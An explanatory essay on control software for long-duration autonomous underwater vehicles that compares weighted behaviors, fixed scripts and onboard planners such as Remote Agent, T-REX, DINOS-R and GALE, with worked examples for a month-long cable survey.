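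Vector summation treats each behavior's preferred action as an arrow and adds the arrows. Headings of 090 and 000 with equal strength combine to 045, which might be reasonable. The method can fail when there is more than one way around an obstacle. Suppose one behavior favors passing north of a net on 060, and another, which keeps the vehicle out of forbidden waters to the north, favors passing south on 120. The average is 090, straight into the net. With objective functions, each behavior would also give 090 a low score, and the solver could choose a side.

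Benjamin and colleagues accept that both older methods have worked reasonably well on a variety of robots, and that scoring every action takes more computing. Subsumption also has an advantage for someone writing orders in advance, who can read the ranking and know which behavior will take priority. Long-range vehicles still use it. MBARI's language for its Tethys vehicles runs a stack of behaviors in parallel, and commands from higher behaviors override those from lower ones. The stack can change with the state of the vehicle and its surroundings, much as modes change the set of behaviors in MOOS-IvP.

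MOOS-IvP has been used a good deal, but probably little on missions this long. By 2010 its developers had tested it for several thousand hours in simulation and several hundred in the water. A single cable survey would last about 700 hours.

### Limits that nobody should trade

A weighted sum works better for preferences, such as staying close to the survey line, than for rules, because enough benefit elsewhere can always outweigh breaking a rule.

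Other kinds of optimization keep limits separate from the objective. *Multi-Objective Optimization in the IvP Helm* (Benjamin, 2026) gives the example of a furniture company with 12.5 units of wood. A table takes two units and earns $20, and a chair takes one and earns $15. The distributor will buy at most eight chairs and wants at least two chairs for every table. Allowing fractions, the best plan is 2.25 tables and 8 chairs, for $165. If a table earned $1,000 instead, the best plan would be 3.125 tables and 6.25 chairs, which still uses 12.5 units of wood. Higher earnings can't lead the company to plan for more wood than it has, because the limit rules out such plans before their earnings are compared.

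He also describes a mine search with a time limit of 9,000 seconds and penalties of 100 for each missed mine and 35 for each false alarm. Missing one mine is therefore about as bad as raising three false alarms. The formula does not give the vehicles extra time for finding more mines.

The helm's weighted total has no such limits, apart from the range of headings, speeds and depths the helm may choose from. Designers often express rules as behaviors anyway. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026), robot boats rescue swimmers using behaviors evolved for the task. Two more behaviors express the rules against colliding with other vessels and leaving the operating area. If behaviors like these compete in a weighted total, the protection they give depends on the weights.

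The staff could try to make a rule unbreakable by giving it a very large weight. If scores run from 0 to 100, a keep-away behavior is certain to prevent a dangerous action when

w × g > 100 × W

where *w* is its weight, *W* is the combined weight of all the other active behaviors, and *g* is the gap between its scores for the dangerous action and for some safe alternative. With three other behaviors at a weight of 100 each, and the 60-point gap between 090 and 060, the weight has to exceed 500. The staff would have to check this again whenever they added a behavior.

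A weight that large also magnifies the small margin by which keep-away scores 000 above 060, so the vehicle abandons the line when a small turn would be enough. A better function would give every safe heading the full 100 points and every dangerous one 0. With a weight of only 3 to 1, the totals would then be 100 for 090, 370 for 060 and 320 for 000, and the vehicle would take the small turn. The collision-avoidance functions in Benjamin's slides have broad flat areas of this kind, which are also quicker to build because one large block can cover each area.

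Even this fails if there is no safe heading. If nets surround the vehicle and keep-away scores every heading 0, keep-away adds nothing to any total. The survey behavior alone then determines the heading, and the vehicle follows the survey line into a net. The solver always returns the best available action and has no way to indicate that that action is unacceptable.

Some rules need a mechanism outside the weighted total, such as flags. When keep-away becomes active, its flag can set a variable that idles the survey behavior from the next cycle, which amounts to subsumption for that pair of behaviors. But the survey resumes when keep-away goes inactive, so the vehicle may turn back toward the net and repeat the maneuver until the staff's time limit on the line runs out.

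For the cable survey, the staff might divide the work like this:

| Part of the orders | Mechanism | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the survey line | Weight | Other behaviors outweigh it, as they sometimes should |
| Keep clear of nets | Flat function with a weight above all the others combined | No heading is safe, or the sonar misses a net |
| Never order a dive below 1,400 meters | Range of depths the helm may choose | The vehicle overshoots the depth it was ordered to hold |
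| Start for home at 647 kWh | Change of mode | The battery estimate is wrong |
| Stay out of forbidden waters | Steering behavior, with the all-stop in BHV_OpRegion behind it | The position estimate is wrong, or the current carries a stopped vehicle over the boundary |

The change of mode is reliable because it happens before scoring. Once the vehicle is in RETURNING, the survey behaviors are idle and produce no scores, so they can't keep the vehicle surveying, whatever their weights. Restricting the depth range works similarly, since the solver never evaluates a deeper dive. The staff can't keep the vehicle out of forbidden waters by removing a heading from the range, because a heading that is safe on one side of the survey area crosses the boundary on the other.

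## Onboard planning from goals in Remote Agent and T-REX

If nets close part of the survey area, MOOS-IvP's modes and helm cannot plan how to use the remaining days on site. An onboard planner can, because it has the goals and a model of the vehicle.

In an early test of onboard planning from goals, NASA's Remote Agent software planned and ran part of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft's work in May 1999. T-REX (Teleo-Reactive EXecutive), which MBARI built for its underwater vehicles, grew partly out of Remote Agent, and Kanna Rajan worked on both. Like operators of underwater vehicles, spacecraft operators have to manage with little contact. NASA designed its Saturn probe Cassini to communicate with Earth for eight hours once a week outside busy periods, according to Pell, Sawyer and colleagues in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*.

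Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) argue in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* that if staff instead write a contingency branch for every problem, the work quickly becomes impractical on a long mission. Remote Agent's model of Deep Space 1 included 12 switches. Even if each could only work or stick, there would be 4,096 combinations, without counting what the spacecraft was doing at the time. Designers usually shorten the list by assuming one fault at a time or by ignoring how subsystems affect each other. Muscettola and colleagues say this can make the software brittle or very inefficient, which is one reason spacecraft need so many people on the ground.

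### Plans made of timelines

Both systems use constraint-based temporal planning. A plan has one timeline for each thing about the vehicle that can change, such as its position, its depth or the state of its camera. Each timeline is a sequence of tokens, and each token describes what is true between a start time and an end time. "Descending to 100 meters" is a token, and so is "camera off". Actions and states take the same form, so the planner can schedule a period with the camera off just as it schedules a turn.

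Constraints connect tokens on different timelines. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, give the rules for Deep Space 1's ion engine. An engine standby period must come directly before and directly after each period of thrust. The thrust must fall entirely within a time when the spacecraft points in one fixed direction, and it uses 2,416 watts.

The planner starts with an incomplete plan that contains only the vehicle's current state and the goals. It then adds whatever the constraints require. If a goal requires thrust, the planner adds the standby periods and the fixed direction, and also a turn if the spacecraft is pointing elsewhere. Each addition can introduce new constraints. When the planner reaches a contradiction, it undoes its latest choice and tries another. The plan is ready when every constraint holds.

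Start and end times can be ranges, so a plan can still work after small delays. For example, in the cable survey, the vehicle must surface for a position fix within 72 hours of the last one. Suppose it finishes a survey line 60 hours after the last fix. The next 30-km line will take 5.6 hours in still water, or 6.9 hours against a 0.3 m/s current, and the climb to the surface takes a little over half an hour.

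| Plan | Earliest time at the surface | Latest time at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | Hour 66.1 | Hour 67.5 |
| Two more lines | Hour 71.7 | Hour 74.4 |

The vehicle can always finish one more line before the deadline. It can finish two only if there is almost no current, and because the current turns with the tide, it could oppose the vehicle on both. A planner that checks only whether some combination of times fits would accept two lines, even though sea conditions, not the planner, determine how long each line takes. The staff can load only the slow times, which wastes some hours in calm water, or load the full range and accept that the vehicle may have to abandon a line partway.

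### Remote Agent's four parts

The Mission Manager stores the mission profile, a long-range list of goals that operators can edit from the ground. It selects the goals for the next part of the mission, usually several days. For the main flight test, the profile contained only two goals, which were to do an hour of navigation work every day and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The Planner/Scheduler turns those goals into a plan. In its model, the navigation goal requires pictures of asteroids, so the planner queries the spacecraft's navigation program to find out which asteroids to photograph. It then schedules the pictures, the turns between targets, and the periods when the spacecraft must hold steady for the camera. If there isn't time for every asteroid, it drops the goals with the lowest priority.

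The Smart Executive carries out the plan and breaks each task into commands as it goes. It treats a goal as a state to maintain for a period. If a device should be on from noon until three and switches itself off at one, the Smart Executive turns it back on. It can run several tasks at once and can have more than one method for the same task.

Mode Identification and Reconfiguration (MIR) diagnoses faults using Livingstone, the program whose successor Ernits and colleagues adapted for Autosub 6000. It uses one model of the spacecraft both to find faults and to suggest the best commands for restoring what the plan needs. Each component's model also has an "unknown" mode for behavior that matches no listed fault, so MIR can detect a failure that nobody foresaw, although it may have no repair to suggest.

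In flight, MIR distinguished a failed sensor from a failed device, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*. When a thruster appeared stuck off, Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

A repair can also cause a new problem. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board served both the mechanism that aimed the engine and the one that aimed the solar panels. Restarting the board could fix the engine's connection, but the spacecraft would temporarily lose control of its panels. The survey vehicle could have the same problem if its mapping sonar and its autonomy software shared the payload computer. Restarting that computer to restore the sonar would also stop the software steering the vehicle. Software that suggests repairs therefore has to take the rest of the plan into account.

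### A camera that would not switch off

The team planned a six-day test in which Remote Agent would be unable to turn off the spacecraft's camera. The intended response shows how the four parts work together:

1. The plan calls for the camera to go off after a session of asteroid pictures, and the Smart Executive sends the command.
2. MIR predicts that the sensors will show the camera off. They still show it on.
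3. MIR identifies a fault in the switch and recommends another attempt. The Smart Executive tries again, several times.
4. After repeated failures, MIR classifies the switch as stuck on and has no more repairs to suggest.
5. The Smart Executive drops the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft on standby, and sends the planner the current state, including the stuck switch.
6. The planner takes the remaining goals from the Mission Manager and makes a new plan that leaves the camera on.
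7. The Smart Executive ends the standby and starts the new plan.

If one of the early attempts had worked and the task had enough spare time to cover the delay, the plan would have continued unchanged. Remote Agent replans only after all local repairs have failed.

The team later shortened the test to two days. The spacecraft's managers worried about temperature effects and didn't want the camera turned off at all, so the team kept the simulated fault active throughout. On 17 May 1999, Remote Agent took control, encountered the fault and produced the new plan. A software bug ended the run the next day, and a six-hour run on 21 May completed the test objectives. The team simulated all the faults by feeding false sensor readings to the software, so the test shows that the response worked on faults its designers had chosen.

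Like the stuck switch, the nets in the cable survey block part of a plan and leave the rest possible. But in the six-day test, people on the ground would tell MIR that the switch worked again while the new plan was running. Nobody can tell the survey vehicle that the fishermen have hauled in their nets. If the model treats a blocked line as permanently blocked, the planner will never schedule another attempt, so the staff would have to write into the model that nets may be gone after, say, five days.

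Standby is also more dangerous at sea. Remote Agent took 50 to 90 minutes to make a plan, and a spacecraft between planets can usually coast for that long. A stopped underwater vehicle in a 0.3 m/s current would drift up to 1.6 km in 90 minutes, farther than the 0.9-km buffer around forbidden waters. For routine plans, Remote Agent avoided this wait by reserving time in each plan to make the next one. The spacecraft's processor ran at only 20 MHz, so a modern computer should plan much faster, but the vehicle still needs something safe to do while it plans.

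### How T-REX divides the work

T-REX keeps the vehicle under control while it plans. The sea can change faster than a planner can finish, as McGann, Py and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, so a single planner that handles everything may always be working from old information. T-REX divides the work among reactors, control loops that each look a certain distance ahead and have a certain time to respond. One early design had four:

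| Reactor | How far it looks ahead | Time to plan | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | The whole mission | Minutes, if necessary | Works out how to meet the operators' goals |
| Navigator | About a minute | 1 second | Turns a destination into dives, waypoints and surfacings |
| Science Operator | About a minute | 1 second | Runs the instruments and can request a different search pattern |
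| Executive | Not at all | None | Passes commands to the vehicle's existing control software |

Remote Agent and T-REX both have components called the Mission Manager and the Executive, but the components differ between the two systems. T-REX's Mission Manager does its own planning, while its Executive only relays commands and reports the results.

Each timeline belongs to exactly one reactor, and only that reactor can set its values, so two reactors cannot put conflicting values on the same timeline. Other reactors can read the timeline and request goals on it. For example, the Navigator requests a dive on the command timeline, which belongs to the Executive.

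All the reactors run on a shared clock that advances in ticks, each lasting one second in the sea trials. At the start of every tick, T-REX reconciles all the timelines with the latest observations, then sends out any goals that are due. The reactors spend the rest of the tick planning. A reactor that needs more time continues in small steps over the following ticks, with the observations updated between steps.

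When an observation contradicts the plan, T-REX discards the expected value and uses the observed one. Suppose the Navigator's plan puts the vehicle within 0.3 meters of the surface, where the model allows a GPS fix, but the Executive reports a depth of 1 meter. If the plan no longer works, the Navigator drops it and plans again from the reported depth, perhaps adding another climb.

This rule ties the plan to the instruments even when they are broken. If a depth sensor stuck at 0.2 meters, every plan would place the vehicle "at the surface", and the vehicle might wait underwater for a GPS signal that couldn't reach it. T-REX also assumes that a value hasn't changed if no new observation arrives. This saves computing because most timelines stay the same from one second to the next, but it makes a sensor that has stopped reporting look like one with a steady reading. As in MOOS-IvP, the staff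 would need a separate check for readings that have stopped or frozen.

### Sending goals at the right time

A reactor that receives a goal too late can't plan for it, and a reactor that sends a goal too early commits itself before it needs to. T-REX sets the timing with a dispatch window. A goal goes to the reactor that owns the timeline when its start time falls within

[τ + λ, τ + λ + π]

where τ is the current tick, λ is the receiving reactor's latency (the most ticks it needs to plan for a request), and π is its planning horizon, the number of ticks it looks ahead.

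At tick 100, a reactor with a latency of 5 ticks and a horizon of 60 receives goals that start between ticks 105 and 165. A goal that starts at tick 200 has to wait until tick 135, when the window reaches tick 200. If another reactor decides at tick 100 that something must start at tick 103, the request is too late and the plan may fail. At 1.5 m/s, the survey vehicle travels less than 100 meters by the end of the window.

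A goal may have a range of start times. If a dive starts at tick 10 and lasts between 50 and 55 ticks, the next leg can start anywhere from tick 60 to tick 65. T-REX sends such a goal as soon as any part of its range falls inside the window. The Executive has a latency and a horizon of zero, so it gets each command only when the command should start. In this example, it would receive the next leg when the dive ended, between 50 and 55 ticks after it began.

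The staff have to choose these numbers before launch. If they set the latency too low, a reactor will receive goals it can't plan for in time. If it's too high, the vehicle will respond slowly because it must make every request further in advance.

### The trials in Monterey Bay

MBARI first ran T-REX in a detailed simulator and then at sea in Monterey Bay, California, with a support ship. The vehicle carried a 244 MHz computer that ran the existing control software and a 367 MHz computer that ran T-REX, an arrangement Benjamin and colleagues call the backseat driver.

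The operators gave T-REX a map of named points joined by legs. The map let the planner calculate the shortest time between any two points, which it needs to decide whether there is time for a goal. On one mission the goal was to reach the point named South. The operators also required the vehicle to surface every 100 seconds and stay up for at least 40 seconds, presumably to keep track of it.

That constraint repeatedly interrupted the transit. The Navigator planned a leg to South, with a dive followed by a run toward the point. The 100 seconds ran out before the vehicle got there, so the Navigator brought it up for a GPS fix. Once the run ended, T-REX compared the distance covered with the distance to South and added another leg for the remainder, repeating this until an observation showed that the vehicle had arrived. When the GPS fix took less than 40 seconds, the planner filled the remaining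 time at the surface with an idle period.

The operators supplied the destination and the surfacing rule, and T-REX planned the individual dives and surfacings. On a longer mission, the vehicle had to visit a point called West and then one called North. It reached West with time left before the next surfacing, and the planner used that time to start toward North. MBARI's team presented this as something a script written in advance couldn't have done.

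The trials tested ordinary operation on short trips in familiar water. T-REX didn't yet account for limited resources when choosing among goals, and the team listed that as its next step. The cable survey needs this ability because the planner must weigh each extra survey line against the energy needed to get home.

### Looking for clouds in the water

MBARI later used T-REX for a harder task, deciding where to take water samples. McGann and colleagues describe two surveys by an underwater vehicle traveling at 1.5 m/s. In one, the vehicle looked for a sheet of suspended sediment over Monterey Canyon. In the other, it looked for a plume of water flowing out of an inlet called Elkhorn Slough. The sheet and the plume move and change shape, so scientists can't know before launch where to sample.

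The vehicle estimated whether it was inside the feature by using a hidden Markov model, a method for inferring a condition that sensors can't measure directly. The condition here is either "in" or "out". Each second, the software updates the probability of each one:

new probability of a state ∝ (chance of this reading in that state) × (chance of having moved into that state or stayed in it)

It then scales the two results so that they add up to 1.

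Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vehicle has a 20% chance of being in the plume and a 90% chance of still being on the same side of the plume's edge at the next reading. Before that reading, the chance of being in the plume is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Cloudy readings occur 80% of the time inside the plume and 10% of the time outside. If the reading is cloudy, the chance of being in the plume rises to (0.26 × 0.8) / (0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.1), or 74%. A second cloudy reading would raise it to 95%, and a clear second reading would lower it to 33%.

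The estimate had its own timeline, so the planner could use it like any other fact about the vehicle. A rule in the model required the sampler to fire when "in" became the more likely condition and the vehicle was far enough from its previous samples. The planner then added the necessary steps, such as choosing an empty container. The vehicle also used the estimate to space its survey lines, depending on whether it had probably met the feature on the last one.

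In the sediment survey, T-REX issued 188 commands in four hours. In a conventional mission, someone would have had to write them all before launch. McGann and colleagues report that on both surveys the vehicle found the feature, sampled inside it and never fired the sampler outside it. This is the developers' own assessment of two surveys, and they set the model's probabilities themselves.

T-REX put a light load on the 367 MHz computer while running 28 timelines in three reactors. The load peaked at 25% inside the feature, mostly from keeping the timelines consistent. Planning used less than 1% of the processor on average, and 90% of the time T-REX did no planning. This suggests that a small vehicle can have enough processing power to plan on board. It also means that the surveys gave the planner little to do, and McGann and colleagues say that the method's ability to handle larger problems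 needs more rigorous testing.

In a statement written around 2010 for a marine robotics meeting, Rajan called T-REX operational and said he believed it was the first such system in marine robotics. By then MBARI had also used it to follow boundaries between warm and cold water that a scientist picked from a desktop computer, and to circle drifting instruments using waypoints computed on board. The software is open source, but he described it as "non-trivial to use". Rajan, Py and Barreiro (2012), in *Towards deliberative control in marine robotics*, report that MBARI was using T-REX regularly.

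That record at sea is longer than Remote Agent's few days in space, although the people who built the systems reported both. It doesn't include a mission like the cable survey, in which the vehicle would rely on the planner for a month. MBARI's vehicles of the time usually ran for tens of hours, often near shore, and a plan that went badly could lose a day's work.

### What people still write in advance

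Remote Agent's reasoning programs could stay the same from one spacecraft to the next. For each mission, Bernard and colleagues say, people must collect the rules for operating the spacecraft, encode them in the model, and design the heuristics, the hints that tell the planner which options to try first. T-REX needs much the same work. For the cable survey, it might look like this:

| What the staff write | Example from the two systems | Cable survey |
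|---|---|---|
| Model | The vehicle is at the surface when its depth is 0.3 meters or less | Speed, power use, time to map a line, how long nets may stay |
| Goals | Reach the point called South | Map the corridor, map the rest, return to base |
| Priorities | Drop the least important asteroids first | Corridor before the rest |
| Constraints | Surface every 100 seconds | Forbidden waters, a fix every three days, turn back at 647 kWh |
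| Heuristics | Which choice to try first when several would work | Try the nearest unfinished line first |

Like BAUUV's goals with values, these entries let the vehicle leave the blocked corridor, map other lines and try again in the second week.

Staff ashore still have to think of the map's purpose and enter it as a separate goal. If each line counts separately, the planner may produce scattered finished lines that don't include a complete route. The staff could add a goal of mapping at least five neighboring lines from end to end, which would give the engineers an unbroken strip 1 km wide. The planner would then favor finishing the strip before starting elsewhere.

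The staff can also limit how much they leave to the planner. Operators could put explicit tokens into Remote Agent's mission profile, and the planner would treat them as goals, check them against the model and add any missing steps. Operators could instead send up a complete plan made on the ground, or one with some goals left for the onboard planner to fill in. On the cable survey, the staff might fix the route out, the route home and the days for surfacing, and let the planner arrange only the survey lines.

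### Errors in the model

An error in the model affects every plan that uses it, while an error in one line of a script affects one step. Suppose the pressure sensor sits half a meter below the top of the hull and reads 0.5 meters when the vehicle is floating. The model's rule for being at the surface would never be satisfied, so no plan could include a GPS fix. The planner could order one climb after another, and each would fail for the same reason.

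A wrong number in the planner's model can do similar damage without making any plan fail. In the earlier energy example, the survey vehicle drew about 2.1 kW instead of the expected 1.5 kW. It would arrive with 1,118 kWh, 471 kWh above the turn-back threshold. If the model still contained the 1.5 kW figure, the planner would schedule 13 days of surveying, but the energy would last only nine and a half days.

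The battery readings wouldn't correct this. Each new plan would start from the right amount of energy but assume the wrong rate of use, so it would be nearly 40% too long. The threshold would still bring the vehicle home, since it depends on the energy left rather than on the plan. But the commander would lose whatever the planner had scheduled last, which might be the second attempt at the corridor. To avoid that, the staff could have the model take its power figure from the vehicle's measurements over the previous few days.

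Errors of this type are common enough to plan for, since about 45% of the 233 problem reports on Remote Agent's planner concerned its model. Testers can also share a model's mistaken assumptions. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) reports that the planner was tested on the assumption that spacecraft turns would never take more than 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour.

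Keeping the rules in a separate model makes them easier to correct, because one change applies to every later plan. Operators could send Deep Space 1 new values during the mission. The survey vehicle can receive a correction only when it surfaces, and only if someone ashore has noticed the error from the little data it has sent.

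## Choosing between a fixed script and replanning at sea

A script doesn't depend on a planner's model, but events during a month at sea may make some of the script's steps pointless. The staff have to decide how much of the mission to script.

### Inside a script

MBARI (2011) archived a script for an 80-km route in Monterey Bay, on which the vehicle dives and climbs continually. Its writer expected the mission to take 18 hours and set a timer for 24. The vehicle aborts if it goes below 300 meters or comes within 2.5 meters of the seabed. The rest of the script mostly repeats the same five steps for each leg:

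| Step | Settings | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Get a GPS fix | 45 readings | 10 minutes, then abort |
| Run along the surface to gather speed | 1.5 m/s | 30 seconds |
| Descend | To 3 or 5 meters | 60 seconds |
| Travel to the next waypoint, diving and climbing | 1.3 m/s, down to about 5 meters above the charted bottom | Usually one second per meter of the leg |
| Ascend | To 2 meters | 20 minutes |

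Each step starts when the one before it ends, and time limits stop an unfinished step from holding up the rest. Operators can also give steps fixed start and end times.

The script's time limits are based on assumptions about sea conditions. A 3,300-meter leg takes 42 minutes in still water, and the script allows 55. The leg would take the full 55 minutes against a head current of 0.3 m/s. In a stronger current, time would run out before the vehicle reached its waypoint, and the vehicle would presumably start the next leg from the wrong place.

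The main advantage of a script is that people can review it line by line. Godin, Bellingham and colleagues (2010), in *Scripting language for state configured layered control*, say they designed the language for MBARI's Tethys vehicles so that people who aren't programmers can write a mission and still be highly certain what the vehicle will do. According to Meckler (2016), MBARI keeps these scripts under version control and checks each new one against a schema, a formal description of the format. A script can also let operators adjust some values at run time, such as a speed, a depth limit or a duration (MBARI, *Mission script structure*, 2026).

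A schema wouldn't catch a mistake like the one in the 2011 script, where a comment puts waypoint A4 at 121.9757 degrees west but the command below it gives 121.2057. That point is nearly 70 km too far east, on dry land. The vehicle would have turned around and headed toward the coast until the 55 minutes ran out, about 4 km later, and then spent the whole next leg returning to where it had turned. The file doesn't record whether anyone caught the mistake before launch.

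### A planner that accepts hand-written steps

A script can also fail when it contains no mistakes, as operators of WHOI's deep-sea vehicle Sentry have found. The operators define waypoints, altitudes and survey zones in Matlab programs, which produce a series of commands for Sentry's Mission Controller (MC). Thierauf (2025), in *Deployment and Development of a Cognitive Teleoreactive Framework for Deep Sea Autonomy*, calls MC a stable workhorse over more than 700 dives but argues for replacing it.

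MC follows its steps whatever happens around the vehicle. If Sentry is an hour ahead of schedule and its sensors detect the plume from a hot spring on the seabed, it can't use that hour to investigate. Scientists therefore have to plan several exploratory dives instead of one that explores and then collects the best data. Operators can change the speed or altitude by acoustic modem, but they can't add a survey zone or a forbidden area. If the vehicle does something wrong, they can't query MC for the reason.

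Thierauf also complains that nobody can predict the limits of MC's behavior except from experience. Sentry's operators have 700 dives of experience, so they can predict those limits reasonably well. The cable survey's staff would have much less experience to draw on for a first month-long mission, even with a script they had read many times.

Thierauf's replacement, DINOS-R, plans from goals but also accepts steps written by hand, which take priority by default. The operator states a goal in symbols, such as "zone A surveyed and vehicle at the surface", and enters the coordinates of zone A separately. The planner then finds a sequence of behaviors that reaches the goal, using the conditions each behavior needs and the effects it should have. After the vehicle finishes a "go to A" behavior, the software infers that the vehicle is at A and checks this against dead reckoning. A mismatch suggests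 that something has gone wrong.

WHOI first ran DINOS-R in simulation alongside real dives under MC, then used it on Sentry's dive 768 in March 2025. Given a zone to survey, the planner generated the survey lines and a plan to descend, calibrate the magnetometer, follow the lines and ascend. Before launch, the operators replaced the generated lines with lines from an earlier dive to be safe. They also removed the calibration, which the planner had correctly included but which didn't matter on this dive.

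Thirty minutes before the survey was expected to end, the operators sent a new goal by acoustic modem for Sentry to be ready for recovery. DINOS-R had a special abort behavior, but the operators didn't use it. The planner produced a plan for Sentry to drop its weights, reposition its thrusters and wait.

Thierauf's conclusion that a planner can match hand-written plans is based on a single dive on borrowed survey lines, which is weak evidence, and the new software also had some trouble with its coordinates. The dive better supports mixing the two methods, since the operators replaced the parts they didn't yet trust and kept the rest. DINOS-R is still in development, but its users write in Python, which far more scientists know than the specialist modeling language that T-REX required. Thierauf says that T-REX never spread beyond a few expert operators and that nobody maintains it now.

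### Gliders with a planner ashore

Underwater gliders have no propeller, so they can work for months. They sink and rise by changing their buoyancy, and their wings turn some of that motion into forward travel. They are slow, so currents push them off course. A glider surfaces every few hours, and pilots ashore can then send it new waypoints by satellite. Nobody can attend every surfacing for months, so gliders often just steer straight for the next waypoint.

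Darvariu, Reed and colleagues (2026) automated the pilots' routine work with a system called GALE, described in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders*. Its planner ran entirely on a server ashore. Each time a glider surfaced, it sent its position and data, and the server planned the next dive during the 5 to 10 minutes of transmission and sent back new waypoints by satellite.

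The planner treats the trip as a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. The state *s* is the glider's position and the time. The action *a* is a heading, measured from the straight line to the goal, and the cost is the duration of the dive. The planner looks for the heading with the lowest expected total time:

Q(s, a) = average over possible surfacing points s′ of [time for this dive + V(s′)]

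V(s′) is the expected time from s′ to the goal if the glider keeps choosing well. In an example with invented numbers, a dive takes 3 hours, and weak and strong currents are equally likely. Steering straight for the goal leaves 9 hours to go in a weak current and 13 in a strong one, so Q is 3 + 11 = 14 hours. Steering 20 degrees into the current leaves 10 or 11 hours, so Q is 3 + 10.5 = 13.5 hours. The planner picks the 20-degree offset, even though the straight course would be faster in a weak current.

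Nobody knows the real probabilities, so a simulator moves a virtual glider through the forecast currents, adding random errors to the currents and the steering. The team tuned the size of these errors on earlier dives. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries thousands of simulated dive sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Eight searches run in parallel, and a vote among them sets the heading.

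The simulated surfacing points were still off by 1.1 to 1.6 km on average, for dives that covered 2.7 to 5.7 km. With errors that large, a single heading plan followed for a week would soon be useless, which is a strong reason to replan at every surfacing.

GALE controlled gliders in two North Sea campaigns in 2025, one to improve the UK Met Office's forecasts and one beside a floating wind farm. The campaigns lasted about three months in total and covered just over 1,000 km. The gliders went back and forth between two points, sometimes using the planner and sometimes steering straight for the goal.

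| Glider | Days | Distance | Average crossing, straight to goal | Average crossing, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met Office | 42 | 665 km | 23.1 hours, 22.6 km | 22.7 hours, 20.5 km |
| North of the wind farm | 27 | 173 km | 40.4 hours, 49.1 km | 28.9 hours, 38.4 km |
| South of the wind farm | 22 | 207 km | 21.4 hours, 29.3 km | 26.8 hours, 33.0 km |

Only the Met Office glider's shorter path was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Darvariu and colleagues report a reduction of 9.55%, though their published averages differ by 9.1%. Since they compared several measures on three gliders, this one result could be due to chance. They describe the southern glider's results as slightly worse, but its crossings took a quarter longer with the planner. Beside the wind farm, the two methods also ran largely in different weeks, so the weather may explain some of the difference in both directions.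 In simulation, where both methods faced the same conditions, the planner cut the average time by 2% to 10%, but the simulations assumed good forecasts and no lost messages.

In early trials about 89% of transfers to the gliders succeeded, and fewer did in bad weather, so each message contained the planner's waypoint followed by two backup waypoints aimed at the current goal or the next one. This was in effect a script for about a day. If the planner had steered to one side to allow for a current and the next message failed, the glider might still turn back toward an old waypoint it should have left behind.

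Beside the wind farm, a fixed rule also overrode the planner. A glider that surfaced outside a safety polygon headed for the polygon's center until it was back inside. This happened on 20% of the northern glider's surfacings and 3% of the southern one's.

The pilots handed control to GALE gradually. At first GALE planned for a "shadow" glider, a copy that received the real one's reports, and pilots checked GALE's instructions without using them. Next they sent the approved instructions by hand. Then they let GALE steer during working hours, and finally all the time.

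### Sharing the planning with people

Chrpa, Pinto and colleagues (2015), in *On Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, gave the operator a larger role than GALE gave its pilots, who mostly monitored a planner that worked alone. They staged a mine hunt in Leixões harbor, Porto, with three small vehicles carrying different sensors. The operator marked areas on a screen and chose the sensors, and a planner ashore decided which vehicle would do each task and when. It could solve problems with 20 tasks in a few seconds. The operator could simulate the plan, change the goals and ask for another plan before sending each vehicle its own script. After the first survey, the operator picked out suspicious objects in the sonar images, and the planner assigned vehicles to inspect them.

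Planned and actual times for travel legs differed by 40 to 60 on average, apparently in seconds. One reason was that the vehicles' own software made them surface for a GPS fix on each move, which the planner's model didn't include. The difference did no harm in a harbor where the vehicles didn't have to meet. On the cable survey, with the seabed 1,000 meters down, an unplanned trip to the surface after each of the 60 lines would take nearly three of the 14 days in total. The harbor vehicles couldn't adapt their scripts under way, and Chrpa and colleagues suggested using T-REX in the future to make that possible.

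A trial at Scott Reef, off western Australia, in March 2015 gave a glider more freedom. Brian Williams of MIT led the development of its control system, Enterprise. According to MIT News' *MIT engineers hand “cognitive” control to underwater robots*, the system's "captain" component chose which sites to visit and when, its "navigator" planned the routes, and another component diagnosed faults. If another vehicle was taking longer than expected, the glider stayed where it was to avoid a collision.

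Coley reports in *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* that the glider revised its plan each time it made contact by satellite. The team added abilities in layers, starting with a reliable glider, then navigation, then route replanning, and finally the riskier science goals. Both accounts rely on Williams and give no measurements, and neither specifies whether the planner ran on the glider or ashore. Williams cautioned that the plans are "only as good as the model" people supply.

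### A procedure for choosing

The staff should choose separately for each part of the mission, since the trip home and the survey lines carry different risks. For each part, they could work through four steps:

1. **Uncertainty.** List what could make the script wrong before the next contact with people. Where the staff can name both the event and a good response, they should write a contingency branch.
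2. **Cost of a wrong action.** If a bad choice could hurt someone, lose the vehicle or take it into forbidden waters, keep fixed steps and hard limits. If it would only waste survey time, a planner can make the choice.
3. **Contact.** If the vehicle can wait for its next surfacing without losing much, plan ashore, where people have fresh forecasts and can review the result.
4. **Testing.** Let an onboard planner make only the kinds of choice that the staff have tested it on. If they haven't tested it, they should load a cautious default instead.

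On the trips out and home, little changes except the current, and a wrong turn could lose the vehicle. A script suits both trips, with the limits and fallbacks already described. Conditions on the survey lines are less predictable, mainly because of the nets, but most mistakes there only waste time.

The nets cover 15 of the 60 lines, including the last ten in the corridor. The vehicle reaches them after 20 lines, with about 225 hours left on site. Under the earlier fallback, it gives up on a blocked line after 11 hours, twice the planned time. We assume that the nets stay where they are and ignore the time for turns and surfacing.

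| Orders | Time lost at the nets | Open lines mapped, out of 45 | Time left for a second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that tries every line in turn | 167 hours | 30 | None |
| Same script, replanned ashore at the day-6 surfacing | 33 hours | 45 | 2.2 days |
| Script with a branch to the far side of the area after two blocked lines | 22 hours | 45 | 2.7 days |
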